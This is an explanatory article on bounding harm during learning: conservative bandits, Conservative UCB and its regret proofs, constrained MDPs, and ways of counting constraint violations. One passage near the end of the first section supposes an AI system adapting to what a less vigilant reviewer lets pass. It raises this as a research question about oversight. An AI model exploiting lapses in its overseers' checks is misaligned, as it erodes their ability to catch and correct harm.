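# Bounding cumulative harm during learning: safe exploration, conservative bandits, and AI systems that learn alongside their overseers

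## What does it mean to limit harm while a system is still learning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by acting, observing the results and adjusting. Nobody gives it the right answers beforehand, so it must sometimes try actions with uncertain results in order to learn about them. This is called exploration, and some of it does harm, as when a trading program places losing bets or a robot arm hits a wall. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as requiring reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety is harder to ensure during learning than during deployment, because the system does not yet know which actions do damage. One line of research tries to measure that damage and keep it within a harm budget,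 which is the total loss, or total breach of a safety constraint, that a learner may cause by any given time.

### A company that cannot lose a tenth of its revenue

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem through a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a little money whenever a visitor clicks on a landing page its engineers have refined for years. The manager suspects that another page would earn much more and wants a learning algorithm to find it. But Zonlex needs cash to operate and cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. Ordinary testing on a tenth of the traffic would respect that limit, but if the two best pages earn almost the same, telling them apart may take too long, and stopping early wastes the possible gain. Zonlex could also run the old page until it has saved enough to cover any later losses, which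 would be safe but slow.

The mathematical model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward from that arm only. Each arm $i$ has a fixed average reward $\mu_i$, which the learner does not know, and individual rewards vary around it. For Zonlex, the arms are web pages, and arm 0 is the current page. Always choosing arm 0 is the baseline policy, also called the default. It is a known way of acting that the learner can fall back on, and the company compares the learner against it.

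The usual score for a bandit algorithm is its regret, the reward lost compared with always having used the best arm. If $\mu^*$ is the best average and $I_t$ the arm chosen in round $t$, the regret after $n$ rounds is

$$R_n = n\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mu_{I_t}.$$

A learner that never improves loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to $n$. Good algorithms keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{n}$ or even $\log n$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Researchers call any growth slower than $n$ sublinear.

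To do this, an algorithm needs a measure of how much it does not know. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit on an unknown average that holds with a stated high probability. For example, after $s$ trials of an arm, Wu and colleagues set the bounds at the observed average plus or minus $\sqrt{2\log(Ks^3/\delta)/s}$, where $K$ is the number of alternatives to the default and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that any of the bounds ever fails. With four alternatives and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.6 after 100 trials and 0.08 after 10,000. The standard algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), always plays the arm with the highest upper bound. An arm with few trials has a wide interval and therefore a high upper bound, so UCB keeps returning to it until the data rule it out. This keeps regret low in the long run but increases losses in the early rounds.

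### Low regret, heavy early losses

Regret measures the total loss, not when the losses occurred. Wu and colleagues ran simulations in which the default arm gives an average reward of 0.5 per round, one alternative gives 0.6 and three others give 0.4. Suppose that a learner spends its first 100 rounds on the poor alternatives and the next 9,900 on the best arm. Its regret is 100 × 0.2 = 20, out of a best possible total of 6,000. That is a third of one percent, which is an excellent result. Zonlex, however, needs at least 0.45 per round, or 45 after 100 rounds, and the learner has earned only 40. Its total is below the floor from the first round and does not get back above it until round 134. Low regret over all 10,000 rounds would not help the company pay a bill due in round 100.

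Real algorithms behave this way too. In the same simulations, Wu and colleagues included Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier method designed to keep its loss against the default small by the end of the run. Its expected regret was very good, but it broke the revenue limit in the early rounds. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2021) attributed the slow adoption of standard bandit algorithms in health, marketing and finance to heavy losses in the initial phase.

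Zonlex therefore needs a second condition beside low regret. Wu and colleagues wrote it as

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for every round } t,$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ for a 10% limit. The left side minus the right is a running balance, which they call the budget. In the simulated example a round on the default adds 0.05 to the balance and a round on a poor alternative removes 0.05, so each round on the old page pays for one bad experiment. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, experiments only when a lower confidence bound on this balance would stay at or above zero.

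### When harm is a separate quantity

Zonlex measures its harm in the same units as its success, but often the two need separate measures. A self-driving car earns reward for arriving quickly and does harm by crossing the middle of the road, and no amount of speed is meant to compensate for that. Unlike with web pages, each action in driving also changes the situation in which the next one takes place.

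A Markov decision process describes such problems using a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In most of the theory, the learner works through episodes of a fixed number of steps and commits to a policy before each episode. A bandit is the special case with a single state and one-step episodes.

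A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost for each action and a threshold $\tau$. The learner must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost per episode, $V_c^{\pi}$, is at most $\tau$. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) is an influential analysis of learning in this setting. It treats the conservative bandit as a special case, where the constraint is that the learner do at least nearly as well as the baseline.

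They also stressed that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. Suppose a fast route has an expected cost of 2, a slow route has a cost of 0, and the limit is 1. The best permitted policy takes the fast route half the time. Its expected cost is 1, even though each trip on the fast route has an expected cost of twice the limit.

At the start, the costs and transition probabilities are unknown, so the learner cannot identify which policies stay within the threshold. Unless someone gives it a policy that does, it will probably exceed the threshold at some point. Results in this field depend heavily on how one counts these violations.

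### Net violation and positive violation

Let $x_k = V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau$ be the amount by which the policy in episode $k$ exceeds the limit, negative if it stays below. Net violation is the plain sum of the $x_k$, which some papers round up to zero when it comes out negative. Positive violation is the sum of $\max(0, x_k)$, so that only the excesses count. (The literature calls them weak and strong violation.) Take four episodes that miss the limit by +3, −3, +3 and −3:

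| After episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess in that episode | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Net violation so far | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Positive violation so far | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The net violation ends at 0 and the positive violation at 6. After 100 episodes of the same pattern, they would be 0 and 150. Efroni and colleagues named this effect "error cancellations". *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learner can be unsafe in every second episode and still get a perfect score, and that driving too carefully tomorrow does not repair a car that hit a wall today.

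The alternating pattern can occur in practice. Many practical algorithms penalize cost, raising the penalty while the learner is over the limit and lowering it while the learner is under. These algorithms tend to oscillate around the right answer. Müller and colleagues traced the cancellations to these oscillations, which other researchers have observed in experiments. Researchers still use net violation, for instance in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026).

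A measure that lets good rounds offset bad ones is right when the cost is electricity or money, because a saving in one week makes up for overspending in another. Zonlex's balance also allows this offsetting, but its condition applies in every round, so the savings have to come first. In medicine, good rounds may not make up for bad ones. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm whatever the average dose.

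A bound on positive violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total violation is at most 6, then at most two episodes can exceed the limit by 3 or more. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that over $K$ episodes, the number that exceed the limit by $\epsilon$ or more is at most of the order of $\sqrt{K}/\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. As a share of all episodes, this bound shrinks as $K$ grows. The bad episodes may still all come at the beginning, and the total is the same for one breach of 6 as for six breaches of 1.

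### Stricter limits

The next step is to forbid violations entirely, so that $x_k \le 0$ in every episode. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, showed that a learner can meet this standard with high probability if it starts with a policy that it knows is strictly safe. That policy's safety margin, the distance by which it stays below the harm limit, gives the learner room to explore. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, cite an earlier proof that the guarantee is impossible without such a policy, even in simple bandits. They consider the requirement mild, since many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. The requirement is harder to meet for an aircraft already in flight than for a recommendation system.

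An episode can stay within its total harm limit and still contain a very harmful step, if the steps before and after it do little harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) counts violations at each step, so safer steps can't offset a harmful one.

All of these measures assume that there will be another episode, but some events prevent one. García and Fernández observed that a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash. In such cases, the natural approach is to limit the probability that the event ever happens. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list this among seven common ways to write a safety constraint, requiring that the chance of entering an unsafe state at any step of an episode stay below a threshold. To limit the chance of a crash over the system's whole working life, the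 constraint has to cover all episodes together.

### Expected harm and harm that happens

The excess $x_k$ is a difference in *expected* cost, so a policy can stay within the limit and still occasionally do severe harm. A policy that does no harm in 99 episodes out of 100 and 100 units of harm in the remaining one has an expected cost of 1. Under a limit of 2, its positive violation is zero in every episode, yet the chance of at least one disaster in 100 episodes is about 63%.

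A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may still limit only an average. Liu and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner uses has an *expected* cost within the limit. The $\delta$ covers only the chance that unlucky data mislead the learner about a policy, so a policy it has judged correctly can still exceed the limit through bad luck. Similarly, the main guarantee in Wu and colleagues' paper applies the floor to the average payoffs of the chosen pages, and the clicks that Zonlex actually receives may fall below it. They also treat a looser version in which the floor need hold only on average over all possible runs, so lucky runs can make up for those that fall below it.

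Du and colleagues wanted the total reward actually received to stay above a floor at every moment, with certainty. They argued that a start-up in debt cannot accept even a small chance of missing its basic earnings. Their method assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the default action gives a known reward. Before each experiment, the algorithm checks whether the total would stay above the floor if the experiment yielded nothing. If not, it plays the default. The guarantee depends on both assumptions, and it fails if nobody can bound the worst case.

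Most work on constrained reinforcement learning offers much weaker guarantees. Wachi and colleagues' survey lists whether each algorithm's safety guarantee holds during training or only after learning has converged. Under one of the most popular formulations, a cap on expected total cost, they list eighteen algorithms that learn by interacting with their environment. Only one of these, DOPE, has a guarantee that covers training. They add that constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually increase safety but reduce reward.

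### Where the problem came from

The question came up in robotics before the theory existed. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández asked how a learner could avoid, or at least minimise, the damage its exploration causes, and tested an algorithm on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. Their 2015 survey sorted the field into methods that change what the learner maximises and methods that change how it explores. They also argued that in high-risk settings some knowledge must come from outside, for instance from a teacher or from demonstrations, because a learner that relies on its own experience has to visit a disastrous state before it can label it as disastrous. This argument has held up well, and the known safe policy in the later theorems is outside knowledge of this kind. When Wu and colleagues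 reviewed the literature in 2016, they found wide agreement that safe exploration mattered but no earlier theoretical treatment of it.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration as one of five research problems. They wrote that engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it comes too near the ground, but nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong for a system that runs a power grid. One of their suggestions was to have a human check potentially unsafe actions. But they noted that the system may explore too often or too fast for people to keep up, that it has to judge which of its actions are risky enough to ask about, and that it needs something safe to do while it waits.

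An overseer is a person or system that can check, correct or stop what an AI system does, and overseers learn too. The theory above mostly assumes that the source of harm doesn't change while the learner studies it. In their main results, Wu and colleagues assume that each arm has a fixed average reward. Stradi and colleagues let the losses change arbitrarily but still draw the safety costs from one fixed distribution. Suppose that a reviewer, after a quiet month, starts to check one action in twenty instead of all of them. An error that the reviewer would have caught in the first week goes through in the sixth, so the same action does more harm than the system's past data indicate. Meanwhile, the system adapts to what the reviewer lets pass. This is two-sided learning, in which the AI system and its overseer each change their behaviour in response to the other. During the transient, the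 period before both settle, each is estimating something that the other keeps changing. The questions are whether anyone can still calculate an upper limit on the harm done in that period, and what could serve as a safe baseline if its safety depends on how closely the overseer is watching.

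## How does a conservative bandit earn and spend a harm budget?

The first of these questions has a full answer when only one side learns. In Zonlex's problem, the harm budget after $t$ rounds is the learner's total expected reward minus Wu and colleagues' floor of $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$.

Each default round adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the harm budget. Playing an arm whose average reward is above $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ adds the difference, and playing an arm below that level subtracts it. The budget must never fall below zero, but the learner does not know how much remains because it does not know the averages of the arms it has played.

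### Saving up before the first experiment

The obvious solution is to save first and experiment later, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. With high probability, the regret of ordinary UCB over $n$ rounds stays below a worst-case bound $R_{\text{worst}}$, which is of order $\sqrt{Kn}$, ignoring logarithms. BudgetFirst plays the default until it has saved enough budget to cover a loss of that size, which takes about $R_{\text{worst}}/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds. It then switches permanently to UCB and never checks the budget again.

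Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round, the limit is 10%, and there are four alternatives and 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $R_{\text{worst}}$ is $\sqrt{4\times 10{,}000}=200$. Each default round adds 0.05 to the budget, so saving 200 takes 4,000 rounds, or two-fifths of the run, during which the learner finds out nothing about the alternatives. If the best alternative earns 0.6, the delay alone loses 400 units of reward. In general, BudgetFirst can multiply UCB's worst-case regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 here.

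### Conservative UCB, line by line

Conservative UCB saves only enough for the next experiment. In each round $t$ it does the following:

1. For every alternative arm $i$, compute an upper confidence bound and a lower one, $\lambda_i(t)$, from the results so far. The default's average is known, so both of its bounds equal $\mu_0$. No lower bound goes below zero, since all averages lie between 0 and 1.
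2. Find the arm with the highest upper bound, $J_t$. This is the optimistic choice that ordinary UCB would play.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on what the balance would be after playing $J_t$:
$$\xi_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\lambda_{I_s}(t)+\lambda_{J_t}(t)-(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t .$$
4. If $\xi_t\ge 0$, play $J_t$. Otherwise, play the default.

The third step counts an experiment against the budget before the learner runs it, as if the arm were going to earn only its lower bound. It also values all earlier plays of an arm at the arm's current lower bound rather than the bound at the time of each play, so the amount counted against the budget for those plays can shrink as data come in.

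### Nine safe rounds for one trial

With the same numbers, the floor rises by 0.45 per round. An untried arm has a lower bound of 0, so the algorithm subtracts the full 0.45 from the budget when it tries one. Each default round adds 0.05, so the budget reaches 0.45 after nine of them, and the first trial takes place in round 10. Until some arm's lower bound rises above zero, each further trial requires nine more default rounds.

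How long that takes depends on the confidence interval. With the simple interval from the previous section and $\delta$ at 1/10,000, the lower bound for an arm whose observed average is exactly 0.6 rises above zero after 142 plays. The table tracks the charge for this arm.

| Plays of the arm | Lower bound | Charge per play | Total charge | Default rounds needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
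| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.45 | 45 | 900 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 96 | 1,920 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 100 | 2,006 |
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 66 | 1,310 |
| 3,100 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The charge per play starts to fall at 142 plays. The total charge keeps rising until about 820 plays, peaks just above 101, and then falls. After roughly 3,100 plays, there is enough data to be confident that the arm earns at least the floor, and from then on the arm adds to the estimated balance.

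A 0.6 arm adds 0.15 to the true balance at each play, so after 100 plays it has contributed 15, while the algorithm has deducted 45 for it. The simple interval makes this gap larger than necessary. With a tighter interval that Wu and colleagues also give, the lower bound rises above zero after 48 plays instead of 142.

### Why the price is added and not multiplied

Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB stays above the floor in every round and has regret of at most

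$$\sum_{i>0:\,\Delta_i>0}\!\Big(\Delta_i+\frac{4L}{\Delta_i}\Big)\;+\;\frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\Big(2K+2+6L\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\max\{\Delta_i,\;\Delta_0-\Delta_i\}}\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best arm's average and arm $i$'s, and $L$ is a logarithmic factor from the confidence intervals, which extend at most $\sqrt{L/s}$ to either side after $s$ plays. The first sum is what UCB would lose by trying inferior arms even without the floor, and the rest is the extra loss the floor causes.

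The proof of safety starts from the confidence bounds, which all hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they do, $\xi_t$ is never higher than the true balance, so an experiment that passes the check cannot make that balance negative. A default round only adds to it.

For the regret, the proof has to limit the number of default rounds. It looks at the last one. The learner played the default in that round only because an experiment failed the check, so its deposits up to then came to less than the total charge for the alternatives, give or take 1. After $T$ plays, the charge for arm $i$ is at most

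$$\big((1-\alpha)\mu_0-\mu_i\big)\,T+\sqrt{LT}.$$

The first part is a real loss or gain and the second is uncertainty. For an arm well above the floor, the first part is negative and eventually outweighs the second, as in the table. For a clearly inferior arm, UCB stops playing it after about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ plays, so the charge stops growing. In both cases, the ceiling on the total charge grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. Dividing the ceilings by $\alpha\mu_0$, the deposit per default round, gives the number of default rounds.

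In the worst case the regret is of the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

The first term is the usual regret of UCB. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the example gives 200 + 80 for Conservative UCB over 10,000 rounds, compared with 4,000 for BudgetFirst. Over a million rounds, it gives 2,000 + 80 compared with 40,000.

These are growth rates, and the theorem's constants make the actual bound much weaker than they suggest. With the tighter interval and the same five arms, the full bound is about 6,500 units of regret over 10,000 rounds, while playing the default throughout would lose only 1,000. The bound is therefore not useful for a run of this length, although it is for runs several times longer. The safety guarantee, however, applies from the first round.

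The constraint's effect on regret also depends on the arms. If the default is almost as good as the best arm, playing it to build up the budget adds little regret, and if most alternatives are clearly worse, the learner soon discards them. If $\alpha$ is as small as $1/n$, the permitted loss over the whole run is less than one unit of reward, so the learner can hardly explore.

### No algorithm can avoid the price

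Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on regret. Under a mild condition on $\mu_0$, any algorithm that respects the floor has, for some set of arms, an expected regret of at least the larger of $\sqrt{Kn}/7.2$ and $K/(52\,\alpha\mu_0)$. The constants are rounded.

The idea is to make experiments lose slightly too much reward for the learner to test every arm properly. Suppose every alternative is worse than the default by a small amount $\Delta$, except possibly one that is better by $\Delta$. Telling a good arm from a bad one takes about $1/(4\Delta^2)$ trials per arm. If all the arms are bad, each trial loses $\Delta$, so testing all $K$ of them loses $K/(4\Delta)$. When $\Delta$ is set so that this equals the whole permitted loss, $\alpha\mu_0 n$, a learner that stays within the limit cannot test every arm properly, so it can miss a good one. It then forgoes $\Delta$ in each of $n$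 rounds, for a total of $\Delta n = K/(4\alpha\mu_0)$.

Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors. The proof of the lower bound requires the learner to meet the floor only in the final round, so requiring it in every round increases worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor compared with requiring it once at the end. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) later improved this lower bound in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. They calculated the budget that a learner needs to earn by running the baseline, and showed that it is both necessary and sufficient.

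### When nobody knows what the default earns

If a company hasn't measured its default precisely, the unknown $\mu_0$ appears twice in the balance, once in the reward from default rounds and once in the floor. Wu and colleagues combine the two terms before bounding them. If the default has filled $T_0$ of the earlier rounds, the combined term in round $t$ is $(T_0-(1-\alpha)t)\,\mu_0$. While the bracket is negative, the algorithm cautiously assumes that $\mu_0$ is as high as the data allow, using its upper confidence bound.

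In the nine-round example the bracket is $9-0.9\times10=0$. The first trial is safe whatever the default earns, because nine default rounds out of ten always bring in 90% of the default's revenue. The regret bound hardly changes, as only the 6 in the last term becomes a 7. This assumes that the default's average is fixed, though unknown. A drifting default is a different problem, which arises once overseers are learning too.

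### When an adversary sets the rewards

Wu and colleagues also study a version in which the alternatives have no fixed averages. An adversary that knows the learner's strategy, but can't predict its random choices, can choose the alternatives' rewards between 0 and 1. The default still pays a fixed $\mu_0$. Since the alternatives have no fixed averages to estimate, the algorithm relies on rewards already received instead of confidence bounds. It follows a standard method for adversarial bandits whenever its total would stay above the floor even if the next reward were zero, and otherwise plays the default.

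The floor holds, but the extra regret is now of the order of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, ignoring logarithms. In the example that is 1,600, up from 80. The square comes from how long the learner has to save. Deposits of $\alpha\mu_0$ per round have to catch up with a possible regret of about $\sqrt{Kt}$, which happens when $t$ is about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. The proof then counts a full unit of regret for every round up to that point, which looks pessimistic. Wu and colleagues left open whether the square is due to the algorithm, the proof or the problem itself. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) studies baseline protection for learners that choose several items at once and face either random or adversarial rewards. It limits the *expected* total loss against the baseline, and rounds that beat the baseline count as negative losses.

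### What the simulations showed

Wu and colleagues simulated the case used here, with a default at 0.5, one alternative at 0.6 and three at 0.4. They averaged about 4,000 runs for each point on their graphs. In the first experiment, they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Conservative UCB did increasingly worse than UCB as $\alpha$ approached zero. In the second, they held $\alpha$ at 0.1 and lengthened the run, and Conservative UCB's average regret per round eventually came close to UCB's. Having to learn the default's value made relatively little difference. Unbalanced MOSS, the earlier method that broke the floor in the early rounds, had significantly lower regret because it could explore at once. So respecting the floor in every round does increase regret in practice, even though there is almost no difference in the worst-case theory.

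*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of this added regret to the learner's pessimistic estimate of its balance. A version of Conservative UCB that was given its true balance had almost the same regret as UCB with no floor, while the ordinary version had far more. The ordinary version underestimated its balance, so it played the default more often than the floor required.

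They made two changes. First, they credit the rewards that the learner has actually received, minus a single allowance for luck, instead of using a separate lower bound for each arm. The single allowance is smaller than the sum of separate ones. For four arms with 100 plays each, the separate allowances add up to an amount proportional to $4\sqrt{100}=40$, while one allowance for all 400 plays is proportional to $\sqrt{400}=20$. Second, when the optimistic arm fails the check, the new algorithm looks for the most promising arm that *passes* and plays the default only if it finds none. Wu and colleagues had suggested substituting the arm with the highest lower bound, but this helped much less in the later tests because the learner often already knows that arm well.

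Garcelon and colleagues tested this on 70 random problems with ten arms, a 5% limit and a million rounds. They reported results for the problem where their method had the smallest advantage. On that problem, crediting received rewards cut regret by 43%, the new rule for choosing an arm cut it by 12%, and the two together cut it by more than 51%. In a test on real users' ratings of jokes, regret fell by more than half. They could not prove that the new method is better in general, and its theoretical bound is of the same order as the earlier one.

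They also considered a manager who looks at the figures only at fixed checkpoints. The learner can then go below the floor between checks, as long as enough rounds remain to make up the shortfall by playing the default. If 100 rounds remain before the next check and each default round recovers 0.05 units, the learner can be up to 5 units short. If the checks are far enough apart, the limit adds nothing to the regret bound. This works only if the learner knows the schedule, or at least the shortest possible interval between checks. If checks can come at any time, it has to respect the floor in every round.

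### Counting the money actually received

Du and colleagues guarantee that the rewards actually received never fall below the floor, which is stricter than Wu and colleagues' guarantee about averages. Du and colleagues' analysis and experiments suggest that the stricter guarantee nevertheless sacrifices less reward. The learner has to estimate the hidden averages with a margin for error, whereas it can add up the rewards it has received.

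Suppose a page yields a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the default always yields 0.5. The first trial again comes in round 10, after nine default rounds. If the visitor in round 10 clicks, the total reward is 5.5 and the floor is 4.5, which leaves room for two more trials immediately, even if both yield nothing. Conservative UCB would still deduct 0.45 from the budget for each of these trials. If the visitor in round 10 does not click, nine more default rounds follow.

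Du and colleagues showed that this check can be put around any standard bandit algorithm with a known regret bound, and that the regret it adds does not grow with the length of the run. In tests with 24 to 144 arms and limits of 5% to 15%, their method played the default less often than Conservative UCB and had clearly lower regret. It relies on the assumptions mentioned in the previous section, a known default reward and known bounds on all rewards. They can relax the first assumption slightly by letting the default's reward vary within a known range, provided that the bottom of the range is above zero.

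### Learning about many actions at once

So far, a trial of one page has given the learner no information about the others. A company that chooses among thousands of advertisements, for visitors who all differ, could not run a separate series of trials for each. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action in each situation by a list of $d$ numbers, its features. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with the same unknown weights $\theta^*$ for all actions and situations. The baseline is now a policy that may choose differently for each visitor.

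Their algorithm keeps a confidence set, a region that contains $\theta^*$ with high probability. It picks the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then adds up the features of all its past experiments and the proposed one, and finds the weights in the set that would make their total reward lowest. It plays the action only if this worst-case total plus the reward from baseline rounds stays above the floor. The check uses the same weights for all the experiments, rather than the worst weights for each one separately.

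The regret is the sum of the linear algorithm's normal regret, which is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithms, and the extra regret from being conservative, which has a bound that does not depend on $T$. In Wu and colleagues' bound, the corresponding term grows logarithmically. The improvement is partly a matter of convention, because Du and colleagues pointed out that the bound on the extra regret contains $\ln(1/\delta)$, and researchers usually set $\delta$ to $1/T$, which brings the logarithm back. The baseline must also earn some minimum reward in every round, since otherwise playing it adds nothing to the budget. Later versions replace the weighted sum with a neural network, and their guarantees depend on further assumptions.

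An unknown baseline causes more trouble in this setting. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, gives the example of a proposed action that is identical to the baseline. If both earn between 0.4 and 0.6 and the limit is 10%, an algorithm that bounds the two separately compares the action at its worst, 0.4, with 90% of the baseline at its best, 0.54, and records a loss of 0.14. But the two rewards are the same unknown number, so the action is certain to gain at least a tenth of 0.4, or 0.04. Cheng's algorithm directly bounds the difference between action and baseline. It can also revalue all past decisions whenever the estimates improve.

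Cheng simulated 200 rounds with a 5% limit, after 20 earlier observations of the baseline alone. When the learner bounded the difference between its action's reward and the baseline's, but never updated the harm charged to past rounds, it fell back on the baseline in 91.8% of rounds. When it updated those charges but bounded the two rewards separately, it did so in 83.8%. With both improvements, the figure was 12.1%. None of these versions broke the limit in any run, whereas an algorithm with no limit broke it in 16.4% of runs. The simulations are small and the linear model is exactly right in them, but the gap between the versions is large and comes entirely from how they account for harm.

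Two other papers change how the budget works. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the learner shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers, never a payoff. Applying the check of Kazerouni and colleagues directly can then make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner in effect never improves. The paper's algorithms instead estimate differences in value between items, and they keep learning from the comparisons made in baseline rounds. In *SHPRR* (2026), the learner cannot earn budget safely by playing the baseline. It must find the best arm with a fixed budget for losses relative to that baseline. If the baseline's average reward is 0.5 and the budget is 5, ten zero rewards at the start use it up. After that, only rewards above 0.5 can restore it.

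### When savings do not carry over

All these methods let good rounds offset bad ones later, which does not suit harms such as a drug's side effects. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) separates reward from cost and requires the expected cost to be at most $\tau$ in every round. The learner needs a safe action from the start, with a cost $c_0$ below $\tau$. Its only room to explore in any round is the safety margin $\tau-c_0$, and it cannot carry unused margin into later rounds.

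If the limit applies to the expected value in each round and the learner may choose at random, it can use the margin by mixing actions. Zonlex could show each visitor the old page with probability 0.9 and an untried page with probability 0.1, which is the same nine-to-one ratio as before but within a single round. Even if the new page earned nothing, the expected revenue would be 0.45. A stricter version requires the chosen action itself to be safe with high probability. The learner can then start from the safe action and move part of the way towards an untested one, if intermediate actions exist. A slightly higher dose of a drug is an intermediate action, but there may be nothing between two web pages.

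For their algorithms, Pacchiano and colleagues proved a regret of the order of

$$\Big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Big)\,d\sqrt{T},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $r_0$ is the safe action's reward and the highest possible reward is 1. If $r_0$ is 0.5, a margin of 0.25 makes the factor in front 3, and a margin of 0.05 makes it 11. The factor multiplies the main term, so its effect does not fade as the run gets longer. Under a cumulative limit the price was a separate term that hardly grows. Judging by these bounds, the right to carry savings forward is worth a great deal to the learner.

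Sharing data between tasks can make up some of the difference. Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, consider $T$ related tasks of $N$ rounds each. In every round of each task, the learner must earn at least $(1-\alpha)$ of that task's baseline. The tasks have different weights, but all the weights are combinations of the same $r$ patterns, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. The learner first plays baseline actions with random disturbances small enough to keep them safe. It then pools the data to estimate the shared patterns and afterwards plays whichever action looks best.

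Lin and Moothedath proved a total regret of order $\sqrt{rNT}$, compared with $Td\sqrt{N}$ for a standard method that learns each task separately. With 100 tasks, 100 features and two patterns, the factors in front of $\sqrt{N}$ are about 14 and 10,000, before constants. The proof treats the features of the chosen actions as independent random draws. They concede that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner selects its actions deliberately. In simulations and on film ratings, their method never broke the limit and had lower regret than separate safe learning. Two methods that ignored the limit broke it often. The rewards in these tests had almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.001), which makes staying safe much easier than with real customers, whose clicks vary between visits. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the same kind of limit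 to a network of agents that act together.

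## What can be guaranteed when actions have lasting effects?

A bandit learner can return to its baseline at any time and receive the same average reward as before. In a Markov decision process, each action also changes the state, so an experiment can reduce the reward the baseline receives afterwards.

A shop's baseline ordering rule might earn 10 a day, with a floor at 90% of that, so each normal day adds 1 to the harm budget. Then the learner tries smaller orders, and the shelves run empty. When it returns to the baseline, the shelves take three days to refill, and the shop earns only 2 a day in the meantime. The floor still rises by 9 on each of those days, so the budget falls by 7 a day, or 21 in all, even though the learner is following the baseline. Restoring the budget takes 21 normal days. A check that covered only the day of the experiment would miss most of the harm.

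### Choosing what to compare

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) were the first to analyse conservative exploration when actions have lasting effects. They rejected three definitions of keeping up with the baseline before settling on a fourth.

One option is to compare long-run averages, meaning the reward per step each policy would earn if it ran forever. These averages ignore the learner's current state, so a learner could meet the condition while the shelves are empty. Comparing the rewards actually received is too strict, because even the best policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck, and an allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of the time elapsed. Du and colleagues could guarantee actual rewards in bandits because they assumed that the default's reward is known. Another option is to average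 over all the runs the learning algorithm might have produced. But the learner sees only one run, and would have to estimate the others by simulating itself in an imperfect model of the world.

The condition they chose takes the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t$ that the learner actually ran, treats that sequence as fixed, and averages over the states and rewards that could have resulted:

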